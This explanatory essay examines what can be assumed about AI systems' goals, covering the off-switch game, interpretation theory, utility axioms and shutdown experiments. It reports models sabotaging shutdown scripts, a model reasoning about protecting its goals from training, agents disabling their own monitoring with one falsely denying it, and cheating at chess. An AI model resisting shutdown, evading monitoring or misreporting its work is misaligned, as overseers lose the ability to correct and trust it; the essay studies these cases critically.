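# What Can Be Assumed About the Goals and Values of AI Systems

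## What does a model assume when it gives an AI goals?

People who try to predict the behaviour of AI systems usually start by assuming that the systems want something, much as economists assume that firms want profit. The assumed goal matters a great deal. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Modellers can draw on a lifetime of experience with people when they make assumptions about human goals. But AI systems come about differently and may value different things, or nothing at all, so modellers have to say where the assumed goals come from.

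*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the question of whether an AI system would let people switch it off as a game between a human and a robot that wants whatever is good for the human. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, which brings the human some benefit U, possibly a negative one. It can switch itself off, which brings zero benefit. Or it can announce the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the off switch. The robot does not know U, only how likely its various possible values are.

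Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to U = 10 and a 40% chance to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A rational human would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot leaves the switch alone. If the robot is instead certain that U = 10, and the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot bypasses the switch. In a third case, the robot has an aim of its own, such as fetching coffee, on which the human's opinion has no bearing. A press of the switch then gives the robot no information about whether its action is worthwhile, so waiting can never beat the better of acting at once and switching itself off. The switch is the same in all three cases, but the robot's aim, or its confidence about what the aim requires, changes.

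A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley is a simpler example of a result that depends on the preferences assumed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates it for an agent that meets six conditions. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when a shutdown button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably press the button itself. The theorem doesn't show which kind of agent people are likely to build. Thorstad adds that a request can change preferences. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it.

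### The vocabulary

A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve another goal. Survival can be either. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) notes that humans often seem to value staying alive at least partly for its own sake, whereas an artificial agent might value it only as a means to its other goals.

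An agent has a *preference* when it ranks one outcome, or one gamble over outcomes, above another. *Value* is the loosest of these words and covers anything the agent gives weight to when choosing. It includes goals and what *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) calls principles, such as honesty or promise-keeping, which concern the nature of an act more than its results. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent with a utility function can compare gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability, as the robot did above.

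A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a modeller gives to possible goals before looking at evidence about a particular system. The modeller's prior about the robot's goals is easy to confuse with the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants, which is part of the game.

### How developers make a current system

The robot's objective in the off-switch game is part of the set-up, but no one writes an objective into a language model that way. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights or parameters. Developers choose the training data and procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. It does this mainly through *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the network's error.

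Training has two main phases. In *pre-training*, the network receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a piece of code, and has to predict what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which is very good at predicting text. Predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had a base model continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. A sensible continuation has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes.

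*Post-training* turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and developers score them and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect human judgements or, for mathematics or code, an automatic check. Developers can then connect the finished model to software that supplies memory, a web browser and other tools, so that it can work through a long task that a user has described in ordinary words.

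Goals could therefore come from the text, the scoring or the user's instructions. A system that scores highly in training may want high scores, what the developers were trying to reward, or something else that went along with reward in the training tasks. It is also unclear who would have the goal. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute goals to the network itself but sensible to attribute them to "the Assistant", the character whose lines the network produces, just as one can speak of what Linda wants.

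### Four assumptions in one

The sentence "the AI wants to stay on" combines four assumptions: that the system has goals, that they are coherent, that they have a certain content, and that they have a certain shape.

Systems seem to have goals to different degrees. A thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine plans many moves towards checkmate, and a person chooses goals and revises them over decades. *Math for AI safety* uses these cases to argue that the field still lacks a precise definition of having goals. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after getting it from another AI agent, which makes it harder to argue, as people long have, that only the human operator has goals. Still, describing a system as having goals may only be a useful way to predict it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance". Goals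 are also hard to infer from performance, since an agent that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be applying the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far a model uses its relevant abilities towards a goal that the experimenters give it. A system with no goals would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it could still produce a convincing plea for its life because science fiction contains many such pleas.

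Coherence means, roughly, that the system pursues the same goals in every setting and trades them off at the same rates. Kokotajlo describes a company that maximises profit but would drop everything to help if a disaster struck outside its doors. If the company were balancing profit against relief, it would send some money to distant disasters, or at least prepare for a nearby one. It does neither; it has one goal in ordinary circumstances and another in an emergency. An AI built this way might protect its own operation during a programming job but accept shutdown during a conversation, so whether it would resist would depend on the setting.

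Most arguments are about the content of the goals, and informed people disagree widely over it. Kokotajlo and two fellow forecasters each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3, an imagined AI system that can do the work of a research engineer. They gave 50%, 5% and 20% for the goal of getting reward, and 25%, 5% and 40% for the goals in the developers' written specification. These numbers are priors in the sense defined above. They differ by up to a factor of ten for reward and eight for the specification, so the arguments the forecasters share are evidently not settling much. Content also includes everything else the system cares about. As Thorstad observes, staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so the modeller can't draw a conclusion without specifying all the goals and how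 much each one weighs.

Shape concerns how far ahead the goals reach and how much would satisfy them. One agent may want a box of paperclips by Friday, and another may want as many paperclips as can ever be made. The content of these goals is nearly the same, but the first agent has little reason to care what happens on Saturday. Bostrom's argument that agents will tend to preserve themselves starts from a final goal that extends some way into the future, and it weakens as that period gets shorter. It still has some force for short-term goals, since even a robot fetching one cup of coffee has a reason to avoid being interrupted.

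### Two opposite errors

When modellers have no evidence about these four matters they tend to fill the gap with something familiar. Two fillings are especially common, and Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, treat them as a pair. *Anthropomorphism* is assuming without evidence that a non-human system thinks, feels or values as humans do. *Mechanomorphism* is assuming without evidence that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, rigid and blind to meaning. (Usage varies. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, keep the second word for seeing machine-like properties in things that are not machines.)

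As an example of anthropomorphism, Yudkowsky and Soares give the prediction that AI systems will resent years of unpaid work and take revenge. They reject this prediction even though it would support their view that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Resentment in people depends on particular neural machinery, and a system can be highly intelligent without it. The mistake comes naturally because people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. The same habit led pulp magazines to show aliens attracted to human women on their covers. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which even moving triangles and circles triggered this habit, and viewers saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Fluent language is a far stronger cue, since until recently only people produced it.

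The matching example of mechanomorphism is an AI that, like a runaway lawnmower, carries out its task so blindly that it wipes out humanity without realising that people would have wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that predicts the world well enough to be this dangerous would know exactly what its operators had meant. They fear instead that it would not care. This matters when modelling an AI's goals, because evidence that it understands human wishes is not by itself evidence that it shares them.

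The chess champion Garry Kasparov made the mechanomorphic mistake. In 1989 he called the idea of a computer world champion ridiculous because machines lack intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him when he could see no forced way for it to win the pawn back, which he had thought no computer would do. He lost that game but won the match, and concluded that the machine's intelligence was inflexible enough to leave him a few more years. Deep Blue beat him in 1997. It chose its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions and scoring them by a fairly simple rule, and this search produced the moves that seemed intuitive. It had no feel for pawn structure, and no desire to win in any sense Kasparov would have recognised. Kasparov was wrong about a machine's abilities, but many guesses about machines' motives start from the same picture of a mind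 with the human parts missing.

Avoiding both errors does not tell us what goals an AI has. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI is much more likely to be indifferent to humanity than to hate it, and that claim needs support as much as the ones they reject. Comparing AI with people is also not always a fallacy. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about AI assistants in human terms and offer evidence for doing so. If the evidence holds up, those assistants have been found to be human-like, and the charge of anthropomorphism does not apply.

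### What would justify an assumption

Modellers can justify an assumption about an AI's goals in three ways. It may hold for any agent of the kind modelled, follow from how developers made the system, or rest on measurement. Others have given similar lists. Bostrom proposed predicting a machine's motives from its designers' intentions, from its human template if it had one, and from instrumental reasons that hold for many final goals. Yudkowsky and Soares advise reasoning from how an AI is made and how it behaves.

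Theorems such as Thornley's give general grounds for assumptions about an AI's goals, but they are useful only to the extent that the real system resembles the agent in the theorem. Thorstad's example of the dog shows that this resemblance can fail.

Arguments from training depend on an accurate account of what training does. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function (a rule scoring the situations it can be in) that would have made it perform perfectly in training. They considered an agent in a new situation where one option is to shut down. For every function it could have learned that favours shutting down, there is another that swaps the score for being off with the score for some state the agent could keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, the swapped function favours staying on,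 and it is assumed to be just as likely. When there are many such states, the functions that favour shutdown are a small minority. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the assumption that all the functions are equally likely. Thorstad objects that real networks learn general features and apply them to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably leave an albino snake alone. If he is right about training, and the behaviour of current models supports him, most of those functions are unlikely to be learned.

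Even measured behaviour needs interpreting. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script and went on answering in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then strengthened the instruction and explained to three leading models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. The models' resistance therefore looks more like persistence with an assigned task than a wish to survive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026)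 is similarly cautious about two other studies. Both found some self-preserving behaviour, but in artificial crises where the researchers had spelled out a goal for the model, so the behaviour may owe as much to the scenario as to any motive.

Being easy to imagine is not a reason to assume that an AI has a particular goal. The vengeful servant and the runaway lawnmower are both easy to picture, and they cannot both be the right default. Bostrom remarks that one can easily conceive of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He uses the example to show that such a mind is possible, and it is enough for that purpose, but it does not show how probable such a mind is.

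## When does behaviour show that an AI has a goal?

People routinely infer one another's goals from behaviour, and they are usually right, but the inference depends on assumptions. If a woman runs after a bus, an onlooker concludes that she wants to catch it. The onlooker assumes that she can tell a bus from a lorry, that she runs in order to catch things, and that she isn't running compulsively. These assumptions are so safe with people that nobody states them, but anyone inferring an AI system's goals has to check them.

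### Treating a system as an agent

Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance is to assume that it works as its maker intended, which is how people can tell, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, which means working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Only the intentional stance is practical against a chess computer. Nobody can trace the circuits during a game, but a good player can look for the best move and expect the machine to play it.

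Dennett knew that one can describe almost anything in this way. His example was a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The description fits, but it lets us predict nothing that we couldn't already predict from the lectern's weight. Describing what the chess computer wants, however, lets us make correct predictions that we couldn't otherwise make. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is little more than being predictable in this way across a wide range of situations. Many philosophers think it requires more. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. He thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, even though we could use the intentional stance to predict its behaviour as well as we predict a person's.

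People readily adopt the intentional stance. Freire and colleagues review an evolutionary explanation, which is that mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator did our ancestors little harm, but the opposite mistake could kill them. Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy. An impression that a system wants something is therefore weak evidence that it does, and it is better to ask what else the system would do if it had that goal. Suppose an AI agent blocks a script that would have shut it down. "It wants to keep running" is a useful hypothesis if it also predicts, say, that the agent will avoid shutdown when it has no work left to do. If it only redescribes the one event, it is no more useful than saying that a lectern stays still because it wants to.

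### Charity towards an unfamiliar mind

An observer who takes the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe and want, which requires a standard for "ought". Donald Davidson's essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973) concerns an interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. The speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains. To know what the sentence means, the interpreter has to know what the speaker believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which is to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson held that if a creature's behaviour reveals no such set of beliefs, we have no reason to think that it has any beliefs.

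In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked what would then determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour reasonable. Another, which Lewis calls charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place, allowing for differences in evidence and upbringing. The first principle is too weak on its own, because an odd desire combined with an odd belief can explain ordinary behaviour. A man who fills a glass at the tap may want water and think that the tap supplies it, or he may want mud and think that the tap supplies mud. Both explanations make his behaviour reasonable, and of these two principles only charity rules out the second explanation.

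Some of this applies to AI systems. Training strengthens whatever succeeds at the training tasks, so it is sensible to expect a system to be competent at similar tasks. A language model has also learned from a vast amount of text about the world its interpreters live in, and they can check many of its apparent beliefs. But there is no similar support for assuming that it wants what we would want in its place. Lewis's allowance for upbringing does not help much, since a person raised in a very strange way still gets hungry and frightened, and it is hard to make sense of asking what a human would want if gradient descent had produced them. An interpreter who relies on charity anyway will repeat the anthropomorphic error, for example by concluding that a system that blocks its own shutdown is afraid to die.

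Giving up the assumption also creates a problem, because an interpreter who sees behaviour that looks pointless can no longer tell whether the agent is pursuing a strange goal well or a familiar goal badly.

### The same behaviour with opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a precise version of this difficulty. It considers a machine that tries to learn what humans want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. The agent's *policy* is what it would do in every situation. Its *reward function* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and must infer a planner and a reward function that together would produce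 it.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy anyway. Without some limit on planners, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Suppose an agent is halfway through a set of maths problems when it learns that a script is about to shut it down. It can rewrite the script and finish the problems, or let the script run. It rewrites the script. At least four combinations of planner and reward explain this behaviour.

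| What the agent wants | How it chooses | Reward for rewriting | Reward for letting the script run | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To carry on | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Rewrites |
| To stop | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Rewrites |
| Nothing | Rewrites whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Rewrites |
| To obey | Chooses well, but overlooks orders that conflict with its task | 0 | 1 | Rewrites |

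The agent that wants to stop behaves exactly like the agent that wants to carry on, because it has the opposite reward and does the opposite of what that reward favours. The agent that wants nothing resembles Block's conversation machine. The agent that wants to obey but gets it wrong is a serious candidate explanation for behaviour in real experiments.

More observation resolves some ambiguities. "Wants to carry on" could mean that the agent wants to finish the problems or that it wants to stay switched on, and an experimenter can separate these by making shutdown the last step of the task. A rational agent will then shut down if it wants to finish, but not if it wants to stay on. But either result fits equally well with an agent that has the opposite goal and always chooses the action that serves that goal worst. This problem remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, where the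 observer knows the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. Any planner and reward that yield a policy also amount to a program for that policy, since one can run the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines turn the policy into an explanation with no insight in it. One can write "do this whatever the reward", or one can give a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does, 0 to everything else, and let the planner take the highest. These empty explanations therefore come close to being the simplest possible. Reversing both signs of any explanation also takes only a few lines, so simplicity cannot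 tell a goal from its exact opposite. (Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a perverse language that gives the sensible explanation a one-character name. The result assumes a language in which the steps just described are short.)

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a human being is far from the simplest. Their evidence comes from human psychology. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates what people want from mistakes like this has to specify how large each mistake is. It also has to specify what counts as a mistake, but cultures differ on this, and one person can give different answers on different days. This part of the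 argument may not hold for every machine. The engineers of a chess program wrote a search procedure and a scoring rule, which together might be quite short. Even then, the empty explanations would be about as short, so simplicity would not be a reason to choose the sensible one.

If all these explanations predict the same behaviour, an observer who only wants to predict this agent as it is now needn't care which is right. The difference matters when something changes. Suppose developers build a successor that has the same reward but plans better. If the original wanted to carry on, the successor will be better at defeating shutdown scripts. If the original wanted to obey and made a mistake, the successor will make the mistake less often. The difference also matters to anyone who tries to give the agent what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever such a helper does, there is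 some reward function, compatible with everything observed, under which the helper falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Which assumptions break the tie

People nevertheless infer what others want fairly well, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Only some of these assumptions are as reasonable to make about a machine as about a person.

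If we assume that the agent is roughly rational, we can rule out the agent that wants to stop and the agent that wants nothing. This assumption can apply to AI systems as well as humans. A training procedure that strengthens high-scoring answers to maths problems is unlikely to produce an agent that always picks the worst answer. But this training supports the assumption only in situations like those it covered, which may not have included anything like a shutdown notice.

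Economists who speak of "revealed preference" assume that people prefer what they choose. Taken strictly, this means that a chess player who loses wanted to lose. Researchers therefore often assume *noisy* rationality: the agent usually takes the better option but sometimes slips, and the odds in favour of an option grow exponentially with its advantage. If one option is worth 2 and the other 0, the agent takes the better one about 88% of the time. This allows for random slips but not for repeated errors. Section 1 described three models that got round the shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. Under this assumption, they would value carrying on two to three units more than shutting down. The calculation gives the same result whether the models wanted to carry on or consistently misjudged which instruction took priority.

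Another general assumption is that rewards depend on outcomes, such as a finished task, rather than on the actions themselves. This rules out the explanation that an agent is rewarded for whatever it does. The assumption is not specific to humans either, but it would also rule out principles such as honesty.

The assumptions people rely on most in daily life are the ones most closely tied to humans. People know roughly which mistakes others make, such as putting off unpleasant jobs, and allow for them. They expect others to want food, company and a long life, and they take most statements about wishes to be sincere. A language model's mistakes may be quite unlike ours, and nobody has shown that it has our basic wants. Its training shaped its statements about itself along with all its other text, so how well those statements match its choices has to be measured.

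Children plausibly learn what "wanting" means by hearing the word applied to thousands of cases, much as they learn what counts as a chair, rather than by fitting planners and rewards to behaviour. This gives them a rough but usable concept of human wants. Applying that concept to a new kind of system is harder, because someone would already have to know what such systems want in order to label the examples.

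Experimenters can run the same AI system thousands of times and change a single sentence of its input, which nobody can do with a person. The system's behaviour can then be evidence for one goal over specific alternatives, provided that someone has stated those alternatives and found a situation in which the goals lead to different actions. An earlier attempt to understand unfamiliar minds failed because the researchers did not do this.

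### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to Washoe, an infant chimpanzee from the American space programme. She learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned more than a thousand signs. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, whom he hoped to take to Africa as an interpreter. Terrace filmed the sessions and counted the signs, and the films showed that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without noticing. Nim's famous sixteen-sign utterance was a string of demands for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace suggested that Nim had learned that signing a lot brought food sooner.

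Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, has been repeating the mistakes of the ape-language studies. They criticise its reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory and overexcited interpretation. In a well-known story, GPT-4 tricks a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep machines out. People who tell the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have played badly. In a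 study of deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did, which is equally good evidence that models follow instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues' argument about shutdown is the closest of their arguments to the problem of planners and rewards. Experimenters tell a model to solve as many problems as it can and also to let itself be shut down. The model sometimes does one and sometimes the other, and the experimenters report that it avoids shutdown. If they had instead told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, the model might have been just as inconsistent, and nobody would have called it dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that much of the alarm may come from the menacing story about shutdown. They also compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly without wanting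 to hurt anyone, which is relevant to the later discussion of personas.

The parallel with apes is imperfect, because a language model's command of language is beyond question and it is the model's wants that are in doubt. Nobody doubted that Nim wanted the orange, and that was a safe assumption about a close relative of ours who ate fruit. The mistake was about his ability to use language.

The critique is open to several objections. The explanation that an AI "was only following instructions" attributes a motive to it, just as "it wanted to survive" does, and needs as much testing. A contrived experiment can show that a behaviour is possible, and some of the original researchers claimed no more than that. An agent that wavers over an off switch can also do harm that one wavering over desserts can't, even if both waver for the same reason. That difference matters a great deal for safety,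 but it doesn't undermine the critique's point about motives. Summerfield and colleagues also give reasons to expect that some AI systems might scheme, including vague objectives and the abundance of human scheming in the training text.

### The shutdown experiments

Researchers have added some of the missing controls in experiments on shutdown. The first results came in May 2025 from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, Palisade ran each model 100 times on a series of easy maths problems and included the request "please allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown script at least once: codex-mini in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. The models from Google, xAI and Anthropic always complied. A hundred runs give only a rough estimate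 of these rates. A model that never resists in 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, and the difference between 7 and 12 could easily be due to chance.

Palisade guessed that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, which may reward getting round obstacles more than following instructions exactly. This explanation doesn't require the AI to want to survive. The AI would be most like the agent in the table that wants nothing, except that its fixed response would be a broad habit of removing whatever blocks its work.

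The team then scaled up to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. The instructions in an earlier post, *shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, range from a polite request to a demand that shutdown take "priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in OpenAI's reasoning models. Developers can put an instruction in the user's message or in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation begins. The models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to carry more authority.

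That last finding is hard to explain by any simple motive. A model that wanted to survive would have no reason to care where the instruction appeared. One that wanted to obey, and understood that the system prompt takes priority, would have complied more often with instructions placed there. The result looks more like a quirk in how the models process instructions, one that nobody would have predicted from knowing people. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the quirk belongs to the planner, and an observer who did not know about it could easily mistake it for a preference.

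Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the follow-up mentioned in section 1, was the sharpest test of a rival explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. Clearer instructions ended the resistance. The company's interpretability team also read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while resisting shutdown and found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The original instructions probably did not make it obvious how to comply, since the model had to keep working in order to be shut down.

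A model that wanted to stay on above almost everything else would have resisted the clearer instruction too, so the experiment counts heavily against that explanation for the models tested. They could still have a weak preference for staying on that a clear order overrides. Palisade's instructions were also not very confusing. A pupil told to hand in her paper when the bell rings, finished or not, knows not to hide it under the desk. Even if the models only wanted to finish the task, they treated shutdown as an obstacle, and a model could do the same in pursuit of any other aim. A more informative experiment would train a model to have a particular aim, leave out the conflicting instructions, and test whether it still resisted shutdown.

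Thorstad distinguishes three easily confused claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that without substantial intervention some future systems will probably do so too, and that some of those future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The experiments support the first claim, but Thorstad doubts that they support the third. He suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could equally be evidence against widespread resistance.

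### Two cases from October 2026

In the shutdown experiments, researchers set up the conflict between finishing and stopping. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reasoning about training in routine tests that mentioned neither training nor future models. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that in one or two runs per thousand, the model reasoned that its present actions might become training material, that a bad action now could make similar ones more likely later, and that it should choose with this in mind.

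A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals intact and pursue them afterwards. In Apollo's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. In *Misaligned!*, the blogger thezvi quotes a commentator who found it unfair to the model to call this deception when it was trying to remain well behaved. thezvi replies, in effect, that a model's tendency to protect its goals from training is only as good as those goals, and that developers need to be able to correct goals that have turned out badly.

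One explanation is that the model has values and acts to preserve them. Højmark and Newman think it more likely that the reasoning grew out of "metagaming", in which a model tries to work out what kind of test it is in and what earns reward. OpenAI has described such reasoning in one of its models, which could correctly recognise a safety test and still misjudge which behaviour the test rewarded. A model that has practised guessing how developers will score its actions could easily start to consider how those scores will affect it. The model may also be echoing the large amount of human writing that now exists about AI training.

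Testing a model in a situation where good behaviour loses points would help to separate these explanations. A model whose only goal is reward should take the points, whereas a model that is protecting its values should sometimes give them up. The model's written reasoning isn't enough to tell the two apart, because it may not give the reasons that produced the action. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which models changed their answers because of a hint but acknowledged the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases.

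The second case comes from ordinary work inside OpenAI, not an elaborate fictional scenario. On 3 October, an agent that was repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of a workplace chat, and it treated this instruction as covering the alerts. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that another agent, which was moving a program to a new setting, removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October. The agent had told the user that it had not removed the monitor. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports several more cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

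OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pursued their tasks too single-mindedly, but said it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards before they read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. This makes it less likely that they simply overlooked the safeguards. But they may have taken instructions too literally and given safeguards too little weight, or they may have preferred to work unobserved and looked for an excuse. The false denial is just as ambiguous, since the agent may have lied or may have reported on its work without checking it.

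The dessert comparison suggests an experiment in which researchers give agents equally loose instructions that could seem to permit removing something harmless, such as a billing record or a spelling checker. If the agents remove those as often as they remove monitors, they are probably reading instructions too broadly. If they stretch their instructions mainly to remove monitors, and never to add monitoring, the case for an aversion to oversight becomes much stronger. OpenAI says it is now testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

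## Must a capable AI act as if it maximised a utility function?

"The AI wants to stay on" contains four assumptions, and coherence is the one people have most often tried to settle with mathematics. If someone could prove that every capable agent acts as if it maximised a utility function, modellers could assume coherence without knowing how developers had built the system. Many writers on AI risk have believed that such a proof exists.

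### The four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out when a single set of numbers can sum up an agent's choices among gambles. Their theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
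- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who would not run any risk of death for a penny, however tiny the risk, breaks this axiom.

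If an agent satisfies all four conditions, and only then, it chooses as if it had a utility function and always took the gamble with the highest average utility.

This makes the agent much easier to describe. Ten outcomes allow infinitely many gambles, but ten numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to predict the agent's choice between any two gambles. The theorem allows any numbers, so the agent may give its highest utility to curing malaria, being switched off or owning teapots. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything either, since the theorem concerns only the pattern of its preferences.

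People often break independence. Many would take $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million, but many of the same people would take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that $1 million has more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million. The second implies that half the utility of $1 million is less than 0.45 times the utility of $5 million, so $1 million has less than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, which contradicts the first. The economist Maurice Allais devised problems of this kind to show that real people do not maximise expected utility.

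### Paying to go in circles

The case for obeying the axioms is that breaking them can be expensive. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagines that he prefers onion to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He starts with a slice of mushroom and gladly pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, another to swap the pineapple for onion, and a third to swap the onion for mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and is three cents poorer. His preferences would lead him to repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds would cost him $3.

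Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes it as a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. The Allais choices can also create a money pump. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person gets to choose between the certain million and the 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, her options amount to a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to be signed up for the larger prize. If she wins the toss, she now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to switch back. If she loses, she gets nothing and is out the first penny.

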